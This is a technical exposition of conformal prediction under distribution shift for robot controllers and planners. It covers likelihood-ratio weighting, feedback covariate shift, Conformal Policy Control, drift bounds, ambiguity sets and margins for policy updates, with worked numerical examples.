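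Clipping the weights at 5 raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 but moved the implied target 18.7 points away from the real one. Clipping reduced the influence of large movements, which also have the largest errors, so the threshold was too low. A higher effective sample size is therefore not evidence of better coverage. The engineer could not restore the coverage guarantee by calibrating more strictly, because 18.7 points is more than the allowed miss rate of 10%. Clipping is safest when it is least needed, as at λ = 0.5, where no weight was large enough for it to matter.

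The experiment shows that weighting works on real prediction errors when the ratio is easy to learn. Here it was very easy, because the shift depended on a single known feature and the logistic regression had exactly the right form. Resampling also made the overlap complete. Running a new policy would change the arm's positions and the objects in view, and the engineer would have to estimate the ratio from camera images without knowing which features matter. The guarantee also covers only one step at a time, as Mittal and Gupta acknowledge.

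### Wear, payload and missing state variables

All of these weights assume an unchanged transition mechanism. Resampling old transitions guarantees this, but a working robot may violate it.

Wear directly violates the covariate shift assumption. If a worn gearbox makes Gaussian prediction errors 20% larger everywhere, a 90% set covers about 83%, and weighting by states and actions can neither reveal nor correct the loss. Adding hours of operation to the input formally turns wear into a covariate shift, but the calibration and deployment data then have no overlap, because deployment always happens at later hours than calibration.

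Payload is easier to handle if the robot records it and the old data include heavy loads. If it goes unrecorded, a change of policy can change the apparent mechanism. Suppose half of all loads are heavy, and a human operator moves fast with 90% of light loads and 10% of heavy ones. A new controller ignores the load and moves fast half the time. Half of the recorded movements are fast under both policies, so every estimated weight is one. But fast movements with a heavy load make up 5% of the old transitions and 25% of the new ones. If these transitions have the largest errors, a 95% prediction set calibrated on the old data misses exactly these, and its coverage drops to 75% under the new controller. If the robot had recorded the load, these transitions would have received a weight of 5.

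The missing assumption is known in causal inference as "no unmeasured confounders", and *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) lists it. In a one-step problem, it holds if the collection policy used only recorded information. Over several steps, that condition is not enough, because a persistent hidden load also affects which states the arm reaches. The same recorded speed may suggest a heavy load under one policy and a light one under another. Adding recent prediction errors to the input can help because they carry information about the load, but it makes the ratio harder to estimate.

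Some methods allow for a limited change in the mechanism. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) bounds the realised risk using both the error in the weights and the change in the conditional distribution. To evaluate such a bound, an engineer needs to know how large the change could be, which cannot be determined from inputs alone.

Wang and Qiao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, instead use a few labelled examples from deployment. Their method is for classification, such as predicting whether a gripper will drop an object. It allows for posterior drift, a change in the probability of each class given the input, but assumes that the old probability is an increasing function of the new one. A grasp that was riskier than another before the gripper wore down is then still riskier afterwards, so the old classifier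 still ranks the cases correctly and only its thresholds need to change. The method sets a threshold for each class from old and new examples together, weighting by the likelihood ratio of the inputs within that class.

In simulations with three classes and a 90% coverage target, the method covered 90.3% with estimated weights. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction covered 81.1%, and calibration on the few new examples alone covered 88.5%. On health records that Wang and Qiao relabelled to produce a suitable drift, the figures were 89.8%, 83.4% and 85.4%, in the same order.

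The old classifier remains useful because the relationship is increasing, but the coverage proof depends on the likelihood ratio within each class, which the engineer again has to estimate. For a robot, uniform wear might preserve the ranking of risky grasps, while a heavier payload could reverse it by making fast movements riskier than awkward ones. The method needs a finite set of classes with examples of each, so it does not apply directly to a world model that predicts a continuous next state.

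## When the new policy is chosen using the calibration data

Likelihood-ratio weights correct for a change of policy only if the calibration data did not influence the new policy. A controller that uses a conformal margin violates this condition, because the calibration errors set the margin and the margin changes how the controller steers. The model's errors may be larger in the new states and actions, so a second calibration could give a different margin. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same circular dependence among agents that share a task, where new margins can change every agent's policy.

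The size of the shift then depends on the random calibration sample. If the sample happens to contain only small errors, the margin is small and the controller passes closer to obstacles. The controller therefore takes the most risk when its margin is most likely to be too small.

### How a margin can make a safe system unsafe

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues demonstrate the problem on controllers that use control barrier functions. A control barrier function h(x) is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller may take only actions under which h decreases no faster than γh, so h decreases more slowly as it approaches zero and never becomes negative.

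The controller has to compute this rate from a learned model f̂ of the system's velocity, so it adds a margin r for the model's error:

∇h(x)·f̂(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ r‖∇h(x)‖.

Among the actions u that satisfy this constraint, the controller picks the one closest to what it would otherwise do. A run's nonconformity score is its largest velocity error. If the score is at most r, the system stays safe.

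In the example, the state x is a single number and the safe region is x ≥ 0, so h(x) = x. Runs start at a random point between 0 and 1 and last T = 2 time units. The model is ẋ = u, but the true dynamics are ẋ = −(1+x)u, so the model is wrong about which direction the control moves the state.

The calibration controller always applies u = −0.3. This makes x rise, so every run is safe. The velocity error is 0.3(2+x), which is largest at the end of a run. Across starting points the score is uniform between 0.85 and 1.39, and its 90% quantile is

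r = 0.3 × (1 + 1.9e^0.6) ≈ 1.34.

With γ = 0.5, the constraint becomes u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34. For x between 0 and 1, the new controller therefore applies u = 1.34 − 0.5x, which lies between 0.84 and 1.34. According to the model, this input pushes the system away from the boundary, but it actually pushes the system across.

| | Calibration controller | Controller with the calibrated margin |
|---|---|---|
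| Action for x between 0 and 1 | −0.3 | 0.84 to 1.34 |
| Largest error in a run | 0.85 to 1.39 | 2.68 to 2.73 |
| Runs that stay safe | 100% | 0% |

Every run leaves the safe region within 0.64 time units. More calibration data would not help, because 1.34 is the exact quantile, with no sampling error. A larger margin would make the controller push harder in the wrong direction. At the boundary, the constraint requires u ≥ r, and the error is 2u, at least twice the margin. No margin r is large enough to cover the error, which exceeds r at the first instant for at least 44% of starting points, whatever the value of r. Without a margin, the controller would happen to keep the system safe, because it would never apply a positive u inside the safe region.

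The calibration errors looked moderate only because the calibration actions were small. This could also happen with a better model than one with the wrong sign, which few engineers would deploy. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested calibrating once and keeping the margin in a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, where the model's errors were largest near the obstacles. The errors stayed within the margin in only 66.8% of runs, against a target of 90%. Recalibrating after every round on data from the latest controller raised this to 87.2%. No run left the safe region with either method, so a margin can fail to cover the errors without causing an accident. On an inverted pendulum, calibrating once was good enough.

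### Freezing the policy first

The simplest solution is to fix the policy before calibration. For a controller built on a learned model, *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) says to freeze both the model and the controller before collecting calibration data, and to recalibrate on new data after any update. For a barrier-function controller, the engineer could choose a margin of 2 in advance, run the controller with that margin and check that the calibrated threshold is at most 2. Calibration and deployment then use the same policy, so the ordinary theorem applies.

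However, the engineer has to run the controller before knowing whether it is safe. If the threshold is 2.3, the engineer must choose a larger margin and collect new data, and the errors may grow again. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid starting over each time by bounding how much the errors can grow when the margin changes.

### Feedback covariate shift

Reweighting offers another way out if the weights take the influence of the data into account. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, define feedback covariate shift in three steps:

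1. Draw n data points independently, with inputs from a density p(x) and outcomes from a fixed conditional distribution.
2. Let the data determine a new input distribution, with density q(x; D) for data set D. The rule may be arbitrarily complicated, but it must not depend on the order of the data.
3. Draw the test input from this new distribution and its outcome from the same conditional distribution as before.

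Their main application is protein design, where a model trained on measured proteins proposes a new one. They also mention autonomous driving, where a model's predictions lead to actions that change the state of the system.

Ordinary covariate-shift weights use one fixed density q in the numerator. Here q depends on the data, so each point needs its own numerator. Suppose calibration point zᵢ had been the test point. The engineer would then have chosen the policy from the other n points, including the one that is actually the test point. The weight of zᵢ is therefore

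q(xᵢ; all points except zᵢ) / p(xᵢ).

With these weights, the prediction set covers the outcome with probability at least 1−α, provided the new policy never picks inputs that were impossible during data collection. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction for policies that learn in rounds: ordinary importance ratios account for the difference between two policies but not for the later policy's dependence on the earlier data.

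The test outcome is unknown, so the procedure repeats the calculation for every candidate value. If the policy comes from a model trained on the data, 100 data points and 100 candidates require 10,100 trained models. For ridge regression and Gaussian processes, Fannjiang and colleagues reduce this to n+1 models, because the predictions change linearly with the candidate outcome. *JAWS-X* (Prinster, Saria and Liu, 2023) describes faster versions that use fewer leave-one-out models or cross-validation and still have finite-sample guarantees.

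If removing one data point barely changes the policy, the weights are close to the ordinary ones. Splitting the data makes the ordinary weights exact. The engineer trains the model and chooses the policy on one part, then calibrates on the other, so the policy is fixed given the first part. But if the engineer then uses the threshold from the second part as a margin in the controller, the policy depends on the calibration data again.

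### Weights from every possible order

A system that keeps learning passes through the circle many times. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, study this case, in which each new input may depend on all earlier data. They also prove a much more general result. Let f be the joint density of the n+1 points in the order in which they occurred. Given the unordered set of points,

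P(test point is zᵢ | unordered set) = (sum of f over all orders with zᵢ last) / (sum of f over all orders).

This follows from the definition of conditional probability and does not require any form of exchangeability. Weighting the scores by these probabilities and replacing the test score with infinity gives coverage of at least 1−α for any joint density.

There are two obstacles in practice. The number of orders grows quickly, from 3.6 million with 9 calibration points to about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ with 19, and the engineer has to know f.

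When a learning system chooses its own inputs, the second obstacle disappears. The density f is the product of the probability of each input given the earlier data and the probability of each outcome given its input. The outcome probabilities are the same in every order, so they cancel. The input probabilities are the system's own selection probabilities, which the engineer can compute.

The number of orders still makes the exact weights hard to compute. After 32 initial points and five chosen ones, they require about 52 million terms. Prinster and colleagues keep only the factors for the latest d choices, which reduces the number of terms to 1,332 when d = 2. This approximation ignores how earlier choices depended on the data, and it loses the coverage guarantee, which requires exact weights.

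The approximation worked well in experiments. In one, a model repeatedly proposed a fluorescent protein, added the measured brightness to its data and proposed another. With weights that allowed for only one round of feedback, coverage fell below the target at the second, third and fourth proposals, while the approximation with d = 2 kept it above the target for all five. With a neural network as the model, d = 3 and d = 4 kept coverage at the target for ten proposals, although some intervals were infinitely wide. In active learning, where a model requests labels for the inputs it is most uncertain about, the approximation with d = 3 maintained coverage over 70 requests.

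These systems can pick any input from a list, whereas a robot's next state depends on its last one. The exact weights are useless for consecutive transitions of a single run. Each transition ends in the state where the next one starts, so the order of the transitions can be recovered from the unordered set. The newest transition is then certain to be the test point, so it receives all the weight and the prediction set is infinite.

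Treating whole episodes as data points avoids this, but it brings back the highly variable products of action probabilities.

### Conformal Policy Control

The methods so far take the policy as given and produce a prediction set for it. *Conformal Policy Control* uses the calibration data to choose the policy itself. The user sets a tolerated risk α, such as a 5% chance of violating a constraint. The method starts from a safe policy π₀, whose risk is at most α, and a new policy π₁, which is expected to perform better but may be dangerous. It then looks for a compromise between them that is as close to π₁ as the data allow.

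If we estimate the risk of many candidate policies by reweighting the old data and then pick the most aggressive one that appears safe, we favour candidates whose risk we underestimate by chance. Suppose 20 candidates each have a true risk of 12%, and the estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The chance that at least one candidate has an estimated risk below 10% is 99.7%.

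Conformal Policy Control instead considers a single family of policies, ordered from safe to aggressive. In context x, the policy with bound β picks action a with probability proportional to

min(π₁(a|x), β π₀(a|x)).

The compromise policy clips the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the safe policy's at β, then rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to one. A small β gives the safe policy and a large β gives the new one. Suppose the safe policy accelerates hard 10% of the time and the new one 80% of the time. The compromise then accelerates hard 33% of the time with β = 1 and 50% of the time with β = 2, and it equals the new policy when β is 8 or more.

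If hard acceleration violates a constraint 20% of the time and gentle acceleration 2% of the time, the new policy's risk is 16.4%. A tolerance of 10% would allow hard acceleration up to 44% of the time, which corresponds to β = 1.6. The engineer does not know these risks, so the method has to find β from the data:

1. Start with a very small β, where the policy is nearly the safe one.
2. Weight each calibration point by how likely its action is under the candidate policy compared with the policies that generated the data.
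3. Compute the weighted average loss. Include an imaginary test point with the largest possible weight and the largest possible loss B.
4. If the result is at most α, increase β and repeat. Otherwise stop and keep the last β that passed.

The direction of the search matters because the estimated risk may not rise steadily with β. A search from the aggressive end could stop at a value where the estimate is low by chance. Starting from the safe end ensures that a value is accepted only if every smaller value has also passed.

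The method can draw actions from the chosen policy without computing the rescaling factor. It draws an action from π₁, accepts it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π₁), and otherwise draws again. This makes the method practical for large sets of actions, such as all sequences a language model could generate.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let β̂ be the chosen bound. If the safe policy's risk is at most α, losses lie between 0 and B, the policies can all take the same actions, and the weights are exact, then

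expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

The stability term ε measures how much the choice of β̂ depends on individual data points. If β̂ is computed from the calibration points and the test point with one of them left out, ε bounds the expected relative change in β̂ when a different point is left out instead. The theorem also assumes that the smallest β passes the test, which the engineer can check.

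With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the guaranteed risk is 24% instead of 20%. The extra term matters more when α is smaller. If α is 0.1%, ε has to be about 0.001 to keep the guaranteed risk at 0.2%. The engineer must estimate or assume ε, because it is an average over data that include the test point.

An earlier theorem in the same paper, for non-monotonic losses, requires the loss to change smoothly with the control parameter. Whether it does depends on the unknown environment. With clipping, the policy must change smoothly instead, and it does, because raising β by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%, regardless of the environment.

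Computing exact weights would again require a sum over orderings. The implementation treats all past policies as a single mixture and takes the largest weight from a sample, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets and contexts. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* builds on the method to control the risk with high probability instead.

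### Experiments with active learning and sequence design

In the active-learning experiment, a Gaussian process chose which records to add to its training data from three datasets, covering robot-arm kinematics, the wing-noise measurements and healthcare use. The experimenters made records infeasible mostly where they departed from the main pattern in the data. The model was also most uncertain about these records and, without control, most likely to choose them. Conformal Policy Control kept the rate of infeasible choices at the 20% target on all three datasets while the prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without control, perhaps because fewer choices were wasted on infeasible records.

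The sequence experiment imitates the design of biological molecules. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols and learned from their scores to propose better ones. The share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80% without control. Control let the user set this share through the tolerance α, and values of α above 0.6 gave slightly better sequences than no control. Such high tolerances are useful when a failure only wastes an evaluation, but a 60% failure rate would be unacceptable for a robot near people.

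A third test used a two-dimensional optimisation problem with an unknown constraint and a tolerance of 40%. An existing constrained optimiser exceeded this rate at all three of its tested settings. Adding Conformal Policy Control brought the rate well below 40% each time, with similar or better rewards.

The experiments support the claim that a user can set the risk directly instead of tuning a penalty by trial and error. But no action in them changes the state of a physical system, and even the robot-arm data are a fixed table of records.

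### What changes in closed loop

Conformal Policy Control needs a safe policy that varies its actions. The clipped policy can only take actions that the safe policy sometimes takes, so if the safe controller is deterministic, the clipped policy has to match it. In the barrier-function example, the calibration controller always applies −0.3, so the search could only return that controller. This would have prevented the failure but also ruled out any improvement. To learn about other actions, an engineer has to add random variation to the safe controller and be confident that it remains safe. As with any action ratio, the engineer also has to know the probability of each action.

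The method also assumes that the distribution of contexts stays the same. For a robot, the context is its current state, which its earlier actions determine. In the earlier car example, speed rises by one level when the car accelerates and drops to zero when it brakes. The old controller accelerates with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.6. We call a step unsafe if the car ends it at level 5 or above.

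In the long run, 3.1% of steps are unsafe under the old controller. Reweighting only the actions gives an estimate of 0.5⁴ × 0.6 = 3.8% under the new one, because it leaves the share of time the car spends at level 4 or above unchanged. The true rate is 0.6⁵ = 7.8%. With plenty of data and a tolerance of 5%, the search would approve the new controller even without clipping. Including the state-occupancy ratio in the weights would correct the estimate, but the engineer would need a new ratio for every candidate β.

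An alternative is to apply the method to whole episodes. The context is then the initial state, which does not depend on the policy, and the loss is 1 if the system violates the constraint at any step. Each weight is again a product of action ratios. Clipping the ratio for the whole episode would require the robot to run an episode and then reject it, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real road. Clipping the ratio at each step avoids this problem, but over T steps a 1% change in β can change the probability of an episode by about T%, which would presumably increase the stability term in proportion.

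The imaginary test point also severely limits how far the new policy can move from the old one. Suppose the engineer has 1,000 episodes of 50 steps from the old controller, none of which contains a violation, and sets the tolerance at 5%. An episode of only accelerations has the largest weight, (p/0.5)⁵⁰, where p is the candidate's probability of accelerating. The weights of the real episodes add up to about 1,000, so the imaginary one can weigh at most about 53. This limits p to 0.54, even if 0.6 would be safe. With episodes of 200 steps, the limit is 0.51.

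## Guarantees that rest on a bound on the shift

Likelihood-ratio weights require the engineer to know or estimate how the data have changed. An engineer who cannot do that may still know an upper bound on the size of the change. The bound can be on the drift from one time step to the next, the distance between two distributions of errors, or how strongly the surroundings react to a new policy.

### Fixed weights for slow drift

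Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration point i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the test point a weight of 1. The threshold is a weighted quantile with the test score at infinity, as in weighted conformal prediction. The difference is that the engineer chooses the weights in advance, without looking at the data, for example by giving recent points more weight. Let w̃ᵢ be the weight of point i divided by the total weight of all n+1 points. Then

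coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ TV(S, Sⁱ),

where S is the sequence of n+1 scores and Sⁱ is the same sequence with the test score and score i swapped. The data can have any joint distribution. With equal weights, this is the swap bound from the first section.

To see why it holds, call a score extreme if it lies above the weighted (1−α)-quantile of all n+1 scores.

1. In any list of scores, the extreme ones carry at most a fraction α of the weight.
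2. If the prediction set misses the outcome, the test score is still extreme after it moves to position i. The test point has the largest weight, so the swap cannot raise the quantile.
3. The probability of a miss is therefore at most the probability that position i holds an extreme score after the swap. This exceeds the same probability before the swap by at most TV(S, Sⁱ). Averaging over i with the weights w̃ᵢ gives α plus the sum in the bound.

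If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and fixed weights do not lower coverage. Likelihood-ratio weights, however, can lower coverage if they are wrong, even when nothing has shifted.

Suppose that the scores are independent and that their distribution drifts by at most ε in total variation per step. Barber and colleagues show that swapping two independent points changes the distribution of the sequence by at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of the two points. For a point j steps old, this is at most 2jε. If such a point has weight ρ^j, with ρ below 1, then for a long record

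loss of coverage ≤ 2ερ/(1−ρ), and n̂ = (1+ρ)/(1−ρ),

where n̂ is the effective sample size. The loss is therefore at most ε(n̂ − 1), and halving it costs about half the effective sample.

For example, if wear increases the standard deviation of a robot's Gaussian prediction errors by 0.02% per step, or about 22% over 1,000 steps, then ε is about 0.0001. The table shows the resulting bound for 1,000 calibration steps and a 90% target.

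| Decay factor ρ | Effective sample size | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 1,000 | 10.0 points | 80.0% |
| 0.999 | 924 | 8.4 points | 81.6% |
| 0.99 | 199 | 2.0 points | 88.0% |
| 0.95 | 39 | 0.4 points | 89.6% |

The bound is pessimistic here, since the true coverage without weighting would be about 86%. But weighting clearly helps, and ρ = 0.99 looks reasonable. With ρ = 0.95, a few recent errors determine the threshold, so the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets would be about 5 percentage points, compared with 2 for ρ = 0.99. If ρ is 0.9 or less, the test point has at least a tenth of the total weight, so the prediction set is infinite.

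This limits how much drift the method can handle at high coverage. A finite set requires ρ above 1−α, so the bound on the loss cannot go below 2ε(1−α)/α. To keep the bound at or below the intended miss rate α, the drift per step must be at most α²/(2(1−α)), which is 0.56% for 90% coverage, 0.005% for 99% and 0.00005% for 99.9%.

Fixed weights can also help after a sudden change of mechanism. Suppose a robot drives onto ice and the distribution of its errors jumps by d = 0.5. After k steps on ice, points from before the change hold about ρ^(k+1) of the total weight, and each adds at most 2d − d² = 0.75 times its weight to the loss of coverage. With ρ = 0.99, the loss could be up to 27 percentage points after 100 steps and 3.6 after 300. The guarantee therefore gives little protection when the robot first reaches the ice, but it recovers as data from the ice accumulate.

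Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most the same sum plus the test point's share of the weight. For slow drift with ρ = 0.99, coverage is therefore between 88% and 93%. As Barber and colleagues point out, the theorem does not determine whether coverage will be above or below the target. Coverage is lower when errors grow over time and higher when they shrink. In their data on electricity use in Australia, the coverage of unweighted conformal prediction fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while that of the weighted version stayed close to it.

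The calculation for slow drift assumed independent scores. When neighbouring scores are strongly correlated, a swap is easy to detect and the distances approach 1, even without drift. If they all equalled 1, the guaranteed coverage would be the test point's share of the weight minus α. A finite prediction set requires that share to be at most α, so the guarantee would be zero or negative for any finite set. Switch coefficients avoid this problem by deleting a stretch of the record, but they stay small only if the distribution drifts very little.

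The relevant dependence is between the scores, and it can be much weaker than the dependence between the states. A robot's position changes smoothly, but if its world model predicts the motion well, the remaining errors may be nearly independent, which makes the bound useful. The bound is much less useful if the model misses something persistent, such as an unrecorded load.

### The common structure of weighted methods

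Fixed weights and likelihood-ratio weights look quite different, but Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, derive both guarantees from one theorem. Imagine that someone reveals part of the information about the data, such as the unordered set of points. The engineer then assumes a distribution Q for the rest, including which point is the test point. The prediction set leaves out outcomes that would make the test score too extreme under Q. If the true distribution is P, then

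probability of a miss ≤ α + TV(P, Q).

A hypothesis test with a false-alarm rate of α under Q has a rate of at most α + TV(P, Q) under P, which is a standard fact.

For likelihood-ratio weights, the revealed information is the unordered set, and Q gives each point a probability proportional to its weight. If the ratio is exact, P and Q agree and there is no loss. If the ratio is estimated, the distance between P and Q is the penalty derived earlier.

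For fixed weights, the revealed information is the whole sequence after the test point has swapped places with a randomly chosen point. Under Q, the swap involved point i with probability w̃ᵢ, whatever the sequence looks like. These probabilities are wrong to the extent that the swap leaves visible traces, such as a jump in a smooth series.

The distance only has to measure how much the joint distribution of the test score and the threshold changes. Changes in the data that affect neither do not weaken the guarantee. But the engineer still needs either the ratio or a limit on the distance, and cannot get the limit from calibration data collected before the shift.

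### Balls of distributions around the calibration data

An engineer can assume that the deployment scores come from some distribution within a distance r of the calibration distribution, without describing how the data drift. These distributions form an ambiguity set, also called a ball of radius r. The prediction set must reach 1−α coverage for every distribution in the ball. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) summarises the formulas for the main kinds of distance.

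An f-divergence measures how far the density ratio of two distributions is from 1. For deployment density q and calibration density p, it is the average of f(q/p) over the calibration distribution, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives the total variation distance, and f(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a threshold covers a fraction β of the calibration distribution, its worst-case coverage within the ball is the smallest z for which

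β f(z/β) + (1−β) f((1−z)/(1−β)) ≤ r.

The engineer raises β until this worst case reaches 1−α. For total variation, the worst case is β − r, so the required calibration level is 1−α+r. This works only if r is smaller than α.

Wasserstein distances measure how far the scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If we can pair calibration scores with deployment scores so that no pair differs by more than ε, the two distributions are within ε in the ∞-Wasserstein distance. Adding ε to the threshold is then enough. A Lévy–Prokhorov ball, which Aolaritei and colleagues use for conformal prediction, also allows a fraction η of the scores to change by any amount. For large samples its threshold is

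(1−α+η)-quantile of the calibration scores + ε.

To compare these corrections, suppose the errors are Gaussian and wear makes them 20% larger. In units of the original standard deviation, the 90% threshold is 1.64. After the change it covers 83% of errors, and a threshold of 1.97 would restore exactly 90%. The total variation and KL rows below use the smallest ball that contains the new distribution, and the last row uses one of several suitable choices of ε and η.

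| Type of ball | Radius | Calibration quantile | Threshold | Coverage after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.088 | 98.8% | 2.51 | 96.4% |
| KL divergence | 0.038 | 96.3% | 2.08 | 91.7% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | ε = 0.3, η = 0.01 | 91% | 1.70 + 0.3 = 2.00 | 90.4% |

The total variation ball gives the widest sets because it includes distributions in which 8.8% of the scores become arbitrarily large. The Lévy–Prokhorov ball suits this kind of change, in which most errors grow a little. An ∞-Wasserstein ball would not work because a 20% increase moves the largest Gaussian errors by an unbounded amount.

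All these radii come from knowing the shift exactly. In practice, choosing the radius is the hard part.

### Where the radius comes from

Such methods are valid for any radius at least as large as the true distance, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they object that the methods require exact knowledge of the ambiguity set. Still, the guarantee no longer holds if the radius is too small, and too large a radius can make the planner useless.

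For 90% coverage, a ball is most useful when the engineer can take its radius from environments already measured and apply it to a new one. The engineer could instead estimate the distance from runs in the new environment, but each run also provides a deployment score, and nine scores are enough for a finite 90% prediction set without a ball. An estimate from fewer than nine runs would hardly be reliable.

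Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2024) apply f-divergence balls to runtime verification in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*. Their monitor predicts, while the system is operating, whether it will satisfy a requirement written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions such as "always stay above 100 metres". The calibration data come from one fixed distribution. Rahaman and colleagues point out that the ball must therefore cover the whole difference between that distribution and the deployment environment, which can make the prediction regions very large.

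Their own planner tries to shrink the ball by moving its centre. It assumes that the environment depends on something observable, such as traffic density, and works as follows:

1. Collect prediction errors in several environments, and train a diffusion model to generate such errors for a given value of the observed quantity.
2. In a new environment, measure that quantity and generate synthetic errors for it.
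3. Calibrate a trajectory tube on the synthetic errors and increase its radius to allow for the difference between synthetic and real errors.
4. Plan a path that avoids the tube, and replan at every step.

The radius now has to cover only the mistakes of the diffusion model, which could be much smaller than the change of environment.

Rahaman and colleagues tested this in a simulated corridor with one controlled vehicle and two moving obstacles. They created ten environments in which the obstacles headed for increasingly different positions, and trained the diffusion model on five of them. They observed the obstacles' average sideways speed during a short initial period and aimed for 90% coverage of the whole path.

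When the vehicle planned only once, calibrating on the original environment led to frequent safety violations, and calibrating on synthetic errors without extra margin led to some. With extra margin, the planner was almost always safe and the prediction regions reached 90% coverage in all ten environments, including the five that the diffusion model had not seen. Replanning reduced collisions for every method, even where coverage was poor, so a low collision rate is weak evidence that the prediction regions are valid.

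The planner can set the extra margin either by estimating the ∞-Wasserstein distance from test data or by using a formula that bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance between the real errors and those from the diffusion model. The 2-Wasserstein distance is a root-mean-square measure of how far the scores move, so it can be small even when a few scores move a long way. Adding it to the threshold, as the planner does, is therefore not enough to guarantee coverage.

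Chebyshev's inequality would give a valid version. If the 2-Wasserstein distance is at most W, the fraction of scores that move by more than ε is at most (W/ε)². This gives a Lévy–Prokhorov ball with η = (W/ε)². Since η must be smaller than α, the threshold must rise by more than 3.2W for 90% coverage and by more than 31W for 99.9%. The bound on W is partly an estimate, because one of its constants is the largest slope found among randomly sampled pairs.

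The planner also takes longer to run. Planning alone takes 42 milliseconds per step, and generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors brings the total to as much as half a second. The simulated vehicle takes a step every 125 milliseconds, so real-time use may require faster sampling or less frequent calibration.

The obstacles in this method may behave differently in each environment, but they do not respond to the vehicle's plan. Rahaman and colleagues leave such reactions to future work.

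### Adding a margin for the change of policy

When a change of policy causes the shift, the engineer can limit the shift by limiting the change. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use this to update a policy in rounds, first for planning among people and then for controllers with a safety filter. They build on adversarially robust conformal prediction, which Gendler and colleagues introduced for data that an adversary may alter by a limited amount, and treat the change of policy as the alteration. If no alteration can raise a score by more than M, adding M to the threshold preserves coverage.

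Take a car that plans its path around a pedestrian. The score of a run is the largest distance between the pedestrian's true and predicted positions at any step. Let πⱼ be the car's policy in round j, meaning its planned sequence of actions, and let ‖πⱼ₊₁ − πⱼ‖ be the largest change in its action at any step. The argument has four steps:

1. Run the current policy n times and compute a quantile qⱼ of the scores, at a level strict enough that, with confidence 1−δ, the radius qⱼ covers at least 1−α of future runs under this policy.
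2. Imagine repeating a run with the new policy, with everything random about the pedestrian unchanged. Assume that the pedestrian's position at any step then differs by at most β_T‖πⱼ₊₁ − πⱼ‖, where the constant β_T depends on the horizon T.
3. The predicted path is the same in both runs. By the triangle inequality, the score rises by at most the same amount.
4. Every run that stays within qⱼ under the old policy therefore stays within the following radius under the new one:

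rⱼ₊₁ = qⱼ + β_T‖πⱼ₊₁ − πⱼ‖.

This radius covers at least 1−α of runs under the new policy, with confidence 1−δ. In the previous method's terms, the shift stays within an ∞-Wasserstein ball whose own radius comes from the dynamics.

Step 2 holds for every pair of policies at once, so the new policy may depend on the calibration data. This removes the main obstacle of the previous section. The policies can also be deterministic and need not overlap. The guarantee doesn't use a product of action ratios, which becomes unmanageable over long episodes.

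The planner needs the radius to find the new policy, but the radius depends on how much the policy changes. The implicit version of the method therefore searches for the smallest radius r that satisfies r ≥ qⱼ + β_T‖π(r) − πⱼ‖, where π(r) is the policy planned with radius r. The planning problem must be solved again for each radius tried.

The explicit version assumes that changing the radius by one unit changes the policy by at most L_U. With κ = β_T L_U, it is then enough that

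r ≥ qⱼ + κ|r − rⱼ|.

If qⱼ is at most the current radius rⱼ, the radius can shrink. Replacing |r − rⱼ| by rⱼ − r and solving for the smallest r gives

rⱼ₊₁ = (qⱼ + κrⱼ)/(1 + κ).

If qⱼ is larger than rⱼ, the radius has to grow, and the same calculation gives

rⱼ₊₁ = (qⱼ − κrⱼ)/(1 − κ).

The second formula requires κ to be below 1. If κ is 1 or more, the error can grow at least as fast as the margin, and no larger radius satisfies the inequality. In the barrier-function example of the previous section, κ is at least 2, so the method would correctly find no valid margin.

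### Quadcopters and pedestrians

In the quadcopter experiment, one simulated drone flew among five others. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set κ to 0.6 and began with a radius of 8 metres. The first quantile was 1.31 metres, so the next radius was

(1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres,

which matches the reported value. Each update keeps 37.5% of the previous radius, so the method approaches a small radius gradually. If the quantile had stayed at 1.31 metres, the radius after five updates would have been 1.36 metres. It was 1.02 metres, so the prediction errors must have become smaller as the policy changed. The drone's reward for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68.

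This experiment does not show that the extra margin was necessary. All four methods compared were safe in every test run, including one that ignored the change of policy. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so a new policy had little effect on them.

The guarantee for this run also covers each drone only separately, in at least 90% of runs. The experimenters computed a quantile for each of the five drones and used the largest as the radius, which by the union bound guarantees only 50% coverage for all five together. Measured coverage stayed above 90%, probably because the small-sample correction was so strict. With 200 runs and δ = 0.05, it made each quantile the 198th smallest error. Calibrating on the largest error of any drone in each run would guarantee 90% for all five together.

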